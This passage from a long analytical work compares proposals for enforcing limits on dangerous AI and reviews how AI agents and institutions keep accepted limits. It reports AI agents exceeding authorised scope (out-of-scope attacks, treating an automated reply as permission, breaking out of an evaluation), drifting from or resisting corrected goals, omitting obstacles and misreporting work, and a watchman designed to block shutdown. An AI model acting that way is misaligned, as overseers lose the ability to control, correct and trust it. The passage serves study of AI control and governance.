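Keeping people from building dangerous technology is only one of the seven goals on Goertzel's list. A narrower enforcer could do that job alone and leave disease, housing and most of politics to others. It might need less power than the Nanny and be easier to stop if it went beyond its job. The proposals range from a superintelligence that keeps the peace to inspectors who answer to rival governments. How much trust each enforcer would need depends on what it must be able to see, what force it may use, how much pressure it would face to widen its mandate, and what happens if it fails.

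### A superintelligent night watchman

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a 2025 essay by an AI alignment researcher, proposes the most powerful of these enforcers, an artificial superintelligence (ASI) modelled on the night-watchman state. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea of such a state, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and stops anyone from taking away its power to do so. The ASI would have those duties among nations. It would prevent invasions, genocides, large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of comparably powerful AIs that might work against it. National governments would still handle murders and ordinary disputes.

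The essay assumes that researchers have largely solved alignment while the United States and China are still racing towards superintelligence. The two countries could then build the watchman together under a treaty. They would agree in writing on its duties and inspect its training to make sure neither had given it a hidden loyalty.

The watchman could easily notice an army massing on a border, but it would also have to notice a few people making a virus, which is harder. The essay proposes minimally intrusive surveillance and suggests that this would probably be enough. But a small group can work on a virus in an ordinary laboratory, so a watchman that reliably caught such groups would have to look into a great many laboratories and might see nearly as much as the Nanny. The watchman would use force sparingly. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would warn it that the invasion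 could not succeed, and if Russia went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone.

Unlike the Nanny, the watchman could keep ahead of the people it supervised, because its duties include making itself more intelligent. It could then safely let other people's AI improve. It may earn money in the world economy to pay for its upgrades. Its builders therefore give up one of the main restraints on the Nanny and rely on the watchman to keep to its job through every upgrade.

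That job is already wider than keeping the peace. The watchman would also stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, stop anyone from locking in an AI-enforced dictatorship, and stop "underhanded negotiation tactics" such as extortion. A reader commenting under the essay explains how a peacekeeper could get drawn into politics. States negotiate today knowing that war is the last resort. If the watchman rules out war, each side's position depends on what will happen instead when talks fail. On Earth, the watchman could enforce existing property rights, but nobody owns the rest of the galaxy yet, so the watchman or the people who write its rules would have to decide who may take what.

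If the watchman misunderstood its job, people could correct it only through a procedure fixed at the start, because it would block any other attempt to change it or shut it down. The essay suggests requiring all the major powers to consent to any amendment, but a power that benefited from a mistake could then block its correction. The essay also sketches a weaker arrangement, in which a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies and an American one oversees everyone else. Neither would be supreme, but it is unclear what would happen if the American watchman moved to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese one moved to stop the American one.

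The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) describes a "gatekeeper", a superintelligence that would interfere only as much as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. It would need to watch AI research and little else, and it would try to discourage researchers before it sabotaged their work. There would be pressure to widen this mandate because it is unclear how early the gatekeeper would need to act. People build AI out of chips, algorithms and expertise, so it would have to decide whether to act when someone starts a dangerous training run, designs a better chip or publishes a promising theorem. Acting earlier is safer but affects many more people. In Tegmark's scenario the gatekeeper holds back technological progress forever, and if people came to regret building it, they could not build anything strong enough to remove it.

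### A police force built from narrow AI

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, the futurist Alexey Turchin proposes enforcing restraint with a worldwide surveillance system made from narrow AI. Narrow AI programs outperform humans at particular tasks, such as breaking codes or finding patterns in data, but have no general intelligence. Turchin assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, so a superintelligent enforcer would be as dangerous as the systems it guarded against.

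Such programs can't take over the world by themselves, so a government would have to do it with them. Turchin thinks the likeliest candidate is the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, such as the American National Security Agency. It would proceed in two steps:

1. It would use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every rival, for example by learning where an enemy keeps its nuclear weapons and how to disable them.
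2. It would use that advantage to install an "AI police" that monitors anyone who might build a dangerous AI and stops them in advance.

The agency would need to see almost everything, including its rivals' military secrets, to know that it was ahead. Turchin's model is the codebreaking machine that Alan Turing built against the German Enigma cipher, which let the Allies read German messages and infer from them that Germany had nothing comparable. The plan relies on the threat of a disarming nuclear strike. Turchin hopes that a rival would give in and accept inspections without a war, but concedes that the agency might have to demonstrate its ability first.

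Turchin also expects any such advantage to last perhaps no more than a year. The agency would have to turn it into permanent control before rivals caught up, with little time for consultation. If it moved too late or misjudged its lead, the result could be a nuclear war. If it succeeded, its officials would have a system that predicts what people will do, and they could use it against tax evaders or political opponents as easily as against AI developers. Turchin notes that China already uses a more limited system against ordinary crime. He lists corruption and a "mafia-state" among the dangers of his plan.

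People hold the power in this scheme, so the question is whether a secret service will keep its restraints, which is an older problem than whether a machine will. In a companion article, Turchin discusses another version, which he considers more remote, where the guard is a human upload, a mind copied from a person's brain into software. An upload would understand human values better than a collection of narrow programs, but it would also have human weaknesses. Goertzel's reply to the worry that power corrupts would not apply to a machine that thinks like a person.

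### An agreement between governments

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that does not rely on an AI to enforce it. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so they want governments to postpone its creation, possibly for decades, until researchers know how.

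The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. The last column of the table gives the time each amount of training would take on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip used in AI data centres.

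| Training run | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval | Up to a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only techniques on an approved list | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars | More than two years |
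| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | More than ten weeks |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best available in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models, and small groups of chips would remain unmonitored. But within 120 days governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to inspection. They would also have to track new chips from the factory onwards. The draft bans or controls research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. It permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

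An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and a technical body under a Director-General would coordinate the inspections. If credible evidence showed that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, any member state could act. It would normally try sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware, even if the offending country had not joined. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

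The draft places many restraints on the enforcer, and rivals with strong reasons to look for violations would police them. The council can act only by consensus, and either the United States or China can veto the technical body's decisions. Inspectors cannot remove data from a training facility, and no country has to accept more than 20 surprise inspections a year. But a surprise inspection also needs consensus, so either of the two powers could block one on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on its spies and, ultimately, on the threat of force.

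Other countries would have much less protection. The two council members could amend the agreement without their consent. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and the others could still attack its data centres afterwards. For a country without a seat on the council, this looks rather like being governed by the two members.

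The mandate would probably grow. Scher and colleagues expect that the limit of 16 chips may have to come down and that the research ban may have to cover new approaches to AI. In an emergency, the Director-General, acting alone, could tighten the rules for 30 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the surveillance would also give governments new ways to repress people, but they think an uncontrolled race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of dictatorship.

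If the agreement collapsed, its members would still have their data centres, and some might start training at once. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A government might also abandon the agreement and race to build advanced AI if it merely suspected another of running a secret project. Still, a failed treaty would not leave an all-powerful enforcer in place, so governments could negotiate another treaty unless somebody had already built a superintelligence.

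### Counting chips and accounting for their time

An agreement to restrain AI development depends on each side being able to catch the other cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to catch cheating by a competent and wealthy state.

These proposals rely on tracking chips rather than looking for data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips and a data centre is fairly easy to hide. A state could spread a large training run over 20 sites with 5,000 chips each. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it, and each site would use only about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. Alternatively, chips could report their location by measuring how quickly they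 exchange signals with servers around the world, but someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake the report.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to rule out a banned training run:

1. The owner keeps a register of every job the chips perform.
2. Inspectors pick some of these jobs and run them again in a data centre that both sides trust, to see whether they get the recorded results.
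3. They add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs explain.
4. The owner passes if the remaining hours are too few for a banned run.

The last step is demanding. Sixteen H100s would need two years, or about 280,000 chip-hours, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A site with 5,000 such chips has 3.6 million chip-hours in a month, so a banned run would use less than 8% of them. Inspectors would need to account for more than 92% of the site's chip-hours every month, and even more if the owner could spread a run over several months or sites. They would also need a data centre that neither side could bug, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.

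A cruder but perhaps more practical method is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data with the outside world. Many chips training a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust it, while chips that only run a finished model need to send out little more than its answers. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but connect the group to everything else by a slow cable. The group could still answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. This needs only small changes to existing technology, though inspectors would have to physically monitor the cables.

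In 2024, most of the methods in the survey still needed years of development. Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could often make up for immature technology by granting more access, such as letting foreign inspectors into the building. The United States and China would have to accept that access, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

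### Checking research

Research is harder to inspect than training because a new idea can begin with one person and a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help. Some are long-established, such as interviews, search warrants and full-time auditors like those in American nuclear power plants. Others depend on AI, such as programs that would read a company's code and alert a human only if they found forbidden work.

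Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could offer informants large rewards, as well as asylum for them and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rewards people who report fraud with 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Plausibly only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable AI, so inspectors could keep in touch with many of them.

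Secret data centres are the most serious gap. A study that Scher cites examined the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide, which is half of what the draft agreement would let anyone own without monitoring. But ideas that work in small experiments often fail at larger scales, and researchers in a secret laboratory would eventually want a big cluster to test or use their discovery. Inspectors could look for such discoveries by reviewing all the code used for training on monitored chips. An unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

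Even a government that only wanted to stop superintelligence could intrude far into people's lives with these measures, and it would have to decide which mathematicians to watch. Besides code reviews, Scher's list includes monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detectors, sting operations and review of papers before publication. He warns that governments could misuse such tools to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

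### Whether a weak enforcer would fall behind

People who favour a superintelligent guard can object that the AI would outgrow its human inspectors, as inventors might outgrow the Nanny, but in a few years instead of two centuries.

Defenders of the agreement answer that inspectors don't need to outwit a superintelligence if they prevent anyone from building one. Advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and a handful of companies control the key steps in making them. By limiting hardware, the agreement would keep AI near its present level, where humans can still supervise it.

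How long this would work depends on research on algorithms. According to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have reduced the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an AI that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²² FLOP in a little over four years. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in a week without asking permission. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

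This is why they want to restrict research as well as chips. Scher informally guesses that criminal penalties would cut effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, the same hundredfold improvement would take about 42 years at 10% of the effort and more than 400 at 1%. But progress might not slow in proportion, because another invention like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could arrive without warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

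The reply also assumes that AI systems cannot yet do the research themselves. In their 2025 draft, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so fewer people might talk to an inspector. Scher and Thiergart point out that security planners now treat an operation with the strength of 1,000 people as the most serious kind of attack, but that a state with advanced AI could run one with the strength of 100,000 experts. A superintelligence might even find a new way to make chips outside the monitored factories. They think it is probably futile to design inspections today that could withstand such an opponent.

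The hardware reply is therefore a good argument for an agreement to stop AI while humans can still supervise it, but it offers little help if governments wait until they have lost that ability.

### When an AI takes over the monitoring

One of the hypothetical futures at the end of Scher and Thiergart's report begins in the 2030s, when an American company develops an AI that can automate AI research. The company uses it to solve the main technical problems of alignment and improves it to a superhuman level. The AI then has the task of setting up a global monitoring system that prevents anyone from developing misaligned AI but gives people democratic access to advanced AI. It replaces the report's methods with much better ones of its own, though putting them into practice still takes time, trust and political support.

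Scher and Thiergart offer this as a plausible story, not a forecast. But they think some worldwide system for preventing dangerous AI is inevitable if humanity develops powerful AI and avoids catastrophe. If they are right, an agreement between governments might only postpone the choice of a stronger enforcer. The agreement could still improve that choice by giving researchers more time to work on alignment and governments practice at inspecting one another.

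Like human inspectors, the AI in this story would have to see every project that could produce a dangerous system, but it could look much more closely. The story does not specify what force the AI may use. The AI's duty to provide democratic access to AI gives it a reason to widen its mandate, because it would have to decide which governments were democratic enough or whose access was unfair. If it made a serious mistake, the inspectors it had replaced might not understand its methods well enough to notice. Nobody in the story can veto the AI's decisions, whereas the draft agreement gives the United States and China a veto over the enforcer's decisions.

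## How well AI systems and human institutions have kept limits they accepted

Every enforcer in these proposals, from the night watchman to the treaty council, would work under limits it had accepted. The nearest evidence on whether it would keep them comes from human institutions and from AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks under written rules. A governing AI might be built in much the same way as these agents, though they have hardly any power. Presidents and members of parliament have real power, but they are people with careers and rivals.

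### Agents told to pursue one goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured *goal drift*, an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned objective over time. Their agent manages a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. Its goal, set in the *system prompt* (a developer's standing instructions), is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. The stocks fall into two groups, so it cannot serve both goals. Over the simulated quarters, the agent receives news and emails that favour the other goal, such as a pension fund's complaint that it needs better returns. None of the messages contains an order to change its goal.

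The main drift score compares a run without pressure to a run under pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks in the first run and 60% in the second, the score is 0.2. The worst possible score is 1.

The test covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI. When the system prompt only stated the goal of maximising profits, all four drifted badly, with scores from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models drifted furthest. With the goals reversed, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Nearly all the drift disappeared when a few extra sentences told the agent that the stated goal was its only one and that it should ignore the other.

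In a harder version of the test, the agent had to switch goals partway through, for example from maximising profits to minimising emissions once the fund reached a certain size. The Nanny would face a similar switch at the end of its term, when it would have to stop blocking more intelligent AIs and install one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, even after 64 steps on the first goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16.

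The agents were worse at undoing old decisions than at making new ones correctly. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones it already held. An AI that stopped acquiring powers at the end of its term but kept those it had would make the same mistake.

Arike and colleagues also tested what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the agent's record seems to cause little of it. Drift increased when they filled the record with examples of the agent answering in gibberish. They infer that agents tend to imitate whatever behaviour is in their own record, but consider the evidence only suggestive.

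### Inherited drift

Newer models do much better on the original test. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, gave it to GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, with GPT-4o mini for comparison. Only GPT-4o mini drifted much over 30 steps under pressure.

The researchers then let GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, and had a newer model continue from its record for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. In the hardest case, where the newer model took over after a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reliably got back to zero drift within ten steps. Most models recovered much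 better in a second simulation, where they ranked emergency-room patients, so whether a model inherits drift seems to depend heavily on the setting.

This result matters because a Nanny would work from its own records for up to 200 years. Even if it resisted every outside argument, it might learn bad habits from one bad decade in those records. The result also supports the advice in *AGI and Lock-in* to tell a fresh copy only what it needs to know, because a copy that read everything its predecessor had done might continue its behavior.

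In another experiment, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps to give the agent the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though it is unclear whether they noticed the change. Persisting in this way would be a failure of corrigibility in a governing AI, but from outside it would look like admirable loyalty to the original goal. GPT-5.1 resisted pressure and also switched promptly when the system prompt changed, which is some evidence that one system can be both stable and correctable, at least when the correction comes through an obviously authorised channel.

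### Rules that conflict with an agent's values

The stock-trading agents had to choose between two assigned goals. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a rule conflicts with something the model itself seems to value. They gave coding agents 12 programming tasks in a row and a rule to follow throughout. Some rules favoured security or privacy, and others favoured speed or convenience at their expense. The code contained comments, supposedly from colleagues or auditors, in favour of breaking the rule. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with each of three models: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

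GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 broke rules that weakened security or privacy far more often than rules that protected it. In the most extreme case, a rule told the agent to save time by skipping a repeated security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed the rule at first but was breaking it in every run by the ninth task. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes broke a privacy rule in response to comments that the data would be more useful without it.

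Many engineers would sympathise with GPT-5 mini, because the rule it broke was bad for security. The experiment therefore illustrates well, on a small scale, the worry that a well-meaning ruler would loosen its own restraints. The agent had accepted a limit, and people then kept giving it respectable reasons to think the limit was doing harm. A Nanny whose restraints made it withhold a cure would face similar arguments for centuries.

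The experiment is also partly reassuring for people who think an AI would preserve its goals. Omohundro's argument is about goals an agent actually has, while these rules were instructions a developer had typed in. The values GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 had learned in training held up well against those instructions. If builders could train a restraint into a governing AI as deeply as these models' concern for security, it might last much longer than a rule in a prompt. Nobody has run a comparably long test on trained restraints, and this experiment used small codebases and somewhat artificial choices.

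### Prohibitions and memory

An AI agent can also become less likely to follow a rule even when no one argues against it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares how well agents follow prohibitions and requirements as the record of a session grows. The agents broke prohibitions more often as the record got longer, but they kept following requirements. For example, they almost always began with a status line, however long the session. An inspector who checked only for required behaviour would therefore miss the broken prohibitions.

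On Goertzel's list, the Nanny's duties towards humanity are requirements, whereas most of the limits on the Nanny itself are prohibitions. A governing AI with the same weakness as these agents would keep working for human welfare and policing everyone else after it had stopped following the limits on itself.

AI agents on long jobs often summarise their record to save space, and a summary can leave out a prohibition. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that has to repair a failed online service but must first wait for a manager's approval. The agents never exceeded their limits when the summary included them, but did so 87% of the time when it kept the task and dropped the limits. Restoring the missing rule prevented the violation in the same situation.

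This failure looks fairly easy to prevent in a governing AI. Its builders could store the restraints separately, with the error correction described in *AGI and Lock-in*, and give the AI their exact wording before every decision. The AI could still misinterpret the restraints.

### Staying within authorised scope

Companies now test whether their AI agents do only what they are authorised to do, even when going further would help with the task. The British government's AI Security Institute published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of a simulated security test in 29.2% of runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks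 after the institute made the limits explicit in the instructions.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models ever did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This is closer to reinterpreting a restraint than to plainly breaking it. Astra used the channel for requesting authority, but then acted on an authorisation that no person had given.

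The figures are hard to interpret because the institute had switched off the safeguards that would normally block attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The number of completed attacks also depends on skill as well as willingness, so GPT-5.5 may have scored zero partly because it was less capable. But similar behaviour has occurred outside simulations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that in July the institute recorded 19 actions aimed at real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours.

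OpenAI's own tests rank the same two models in the opposite order. One test gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it exceeds its scope. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that Sol went beyond its limits in 48% of cases without extra safeguards, and Astra in none. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its internal use and found about half as much serious misbehaviour in Astra as in Sol.

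| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security, on the institute's simulation: completed an attack outside the scope | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs |
| ETV Bharat, on OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks: exceeded its scope | 48% of cases | 0% of cases |
| OpenAI, on its simulated coding tasks: serious misbehaviour | Basis for comparison | About half as much |

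All of these results may be correct, because the tests covered different situations. OpenAI based its scope test on a real incident in July, when its agents broke out of an evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Developers can learn to prevent a failure they have seen, but the improvement may not carry over to a new one. The institute warned that a full assessment must also find failures that have not occurred in earlier models. A governing AI would meet far stranger situations in 200 years than any agent has met in testing.

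On the day the institute published its figures, OpenAI announced that it had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model had become better at finishing hard tasks. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope against letting it push through obstacles. The Nanny's builders would face the same difficulty, because the Nanny would need great persistence to find every hidden laboratory.

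OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, shows that the new model did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. These models are quickly becoming more capable, but their respect for limits has not improved steadily as they do.

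### Constitutions

Human institutions have a much longer record than AI systems. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), the political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789. About half last less than 19 years, and only about one in five reaches 50. A typical constitution therefore has around a 3.6% chance of ending each year. To have a 95% chance of lasting 200 years, a single restraint would need a yearly chance of ending of only 0.026%.

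Many constitutions ended because of coups, revolutions or defeat in war, and a governing AI with unchallenged power might never face any of these. The figures also measure how long a text survives rather than whether anyone obeys it, since a dictator can ignore a constitution without repealing it and a free country can replace one it has always respected. The United States has kept the same constitution since 1789 and Norway since 1814, so written limits can outlast the Nanny's whole term, though both countries have amended theirs many times.

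Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions tend to last longer if they are reasonably easy to amend, are detailed, and involve many groups in their drafting. If the same is true of a governing AI, Goertzel's list of goals is poorly designed, because it is short and vaguely worded and has no amendment procedure. A more rigid rule may not be safer, because people who cannot amend a rule have more reason to abandon it altogether when circumstances change.

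### Term limits

Presidential term limits are probably the closest human equivalent of the Nanny's 200-year term. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues examined presidents around the world since 2000. At least a third of those who reached their term limit tried to stay in power, and roughly two-thirds of these attempts succeeded. On those figures, the limit held in nearly 80% of cases.

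Most of the presidents tried to amend the constitution, and none simply ignored it. Others adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, asked a court to reinterpret the limit, postponed the election, or installed a loyal successor they expected to control. Bolivia's constitutional court ruled in 2017 that term limits violated the president's human rights, although voters had refused to relax them the year before. In Russia, Vladimir Putin became prime minister in 2008 while his ally Dmitry Medvedev served as president, then returned to the presidency in 2012. A Nanny that passed control to a slightly improved copy of itself in year 199 would be doing much the same thing as Putin.

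When presidents tried and failed to stay past their term limits, it was usually because many people resisted. Blaise Compaoré of Burkina Faso fled in 2014 after crowds protested against his plan to extend his rule. Courts stopped presidents less often, but in 2010 Colombia's constitutional court blocked a referendum that would have let Álvaro Uribe run for a third term, and he left office on schedule.

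The dictator of the Roman Republic held a position closer still to the Nanny's. In an emergency, the Romans could give one man extraordinary powers for at most six months. By the traditional account, dozens of dictators over about three centuries gave up power on time, often early. The limit failed in the first century BC, when Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar later had himself made dictator for life. Both men commanded armies more loyal to them than to the state. Earlier dictators had lived among other powerful families who could have punished them for staying in office.

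These cases give some support to Goertzel's claim that corruption by power is a human problem, since presidents who cling to office often want wealth or fear prosecution. They are less encouraging about limits that nobody can enforce, because even leaders who kept to their terms usually knew that voters, generals or rivals might remove them. We can't tell from these cases how many would have left if they had been as secure as a governing AI.

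### Emergency powers that expire

Legislatures often give emergency powers an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, but governments have renewed some of these powers for decades. Britain's terrorism law of 1974 had "temporary provisions" in its title and would have lapsed after six months without renewal. Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2000. In the United States, a declared national emergency ends after a year unless the president continues it, and presidents have continued the one over Iran since 1979.

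When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It later made 14 of them permanent and repeatedly extended the other two, which lapsed in 2020 when the House and Senate failed to agree. In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), the legal scholar Emily Berman found that such deadlines had rarely led Congress to take powers away, but had led to closer oversight because officials who wanted a renewal had to answer questions.

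Some expiry dates worked as planned. Canada's parliament let two special police powers lapse in 2007, five years after they came into force, though it restored them in 2013. The Liberals had introduced the powers while in government but voted against renewing them once in opposition. Most of the temporary provisions in Britain's Coronavirus Act had also expired by March 2022, two years after it passed.

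These cases had two advantages that a governing AI might lack. In Canada, power had changed hands, so the people deciding on renewal were no longer the people using the powers. In Britain, the emergency had visibly eased. The danger that justifies the Nanny would never visibly pass, because people would still know how to build dangerous technology, and each quiet year could count as proof that the Nanny's powers were working.

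### Anthropic's pledge to pause

AI companies have accepted limits too. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor and Transformer reported the change at the time. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

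The reason was competition. Suppose five equally advanced companies each create a fifth of the danger. If only one pauses, it removes at most a fifth of the danger, and perhaps much less if its customers and researchers move to the others, but it bears all the losses from pausing. It may also believe that the other companies are less careful. A pledge the company made when it had no close competitors can come to seem pointless or even harmful, even if the company is as concerned about safety as before.

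A singleton would not face this pressure in the same way. If a governing AI halted a line of research everywhere, no rival would continue it, so the pause would remove the whole danger from that research. Waiting would delay the benefits, but the AI would not lose its position. Anthropic's change of policy is therefore strong evidence about promises between competitors but much weaker evidence about a ruler with no competitors. It would apply more directly to a governing AI in its first years, when another system might still overtake it, or to the two rival watchmen that would oversee each other's countries.

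Competitive pressure doesn't always prevent restraint, either. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals were releasing new models. Digital Trends reports that after an agent got past its network restrictions in September, OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable systems use tools. Both decisions were costly, and OpenAI made them under heavy public scrutiny.

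A singleton would face less of that scrutiny because it would have no competitors. Anthropic changed its policy publicly, journalists compared the new text with the old, and anyone who objected could buy from another company or go to work for one. Nobody could leave a governing AI for a rival. Having no rivals also wouldn't protect a singleton from the kind of pressure the coding agents faced. GPT-5 mini abandoned its rule about security checks without any competitor to beat, after a series of messages arguing that the rule put people at risk.

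## Whether outsiders could verify a governing AI's restraints

The record of other agents and institutions can suggest how a governing AI might behave, but people would want evidence about the particular machine before they relied on it. Take the Nanny's limit on raising its own intelligence. To confirm that the limit was working, without taking the Nanny's word for it, outsiders would have to establish three facts:

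- the machine runs the rule that its builders published, with no hidden exception;
- it is obeying the rule now;
- it will still obey the rule after it has learned new things or received an upgrade.

Evidence for one of these facts may reveal little about the others. In the coding experiment described earlier, GPT-5 mini followed its rule about security checks at first but later broke it, although its instructions had not changed. An inspector who read those instructions and watched only the first task would have found nothing wrong.

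### What computability theory rules out

A mathematical proof would be the strongest evidence, because it could cover every situation the machine might meet, including those no tester would think of. Some computer scientists argue that no such proof is possible for a superintelligence. Their argument starts from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this correctly in every case.

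Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, extend his result to harm. Suppose somebody has a perfect checker, which takes any program and reports correctly whether running it would harm humans. The argument goes as follows:

1. Choose any program T and any input for it.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input in isolation, where it can hurt nobody, and then does something harmful.
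3. The new program harms people only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. The checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no perfect checker exists.

The argument also applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that if some programs have a given property of what programs do and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Even with a precise definition of "rapidly", nobody could write a checker that correctly determines, for every possible AI, whether it will keep the Nanny's limit on its intelligence.

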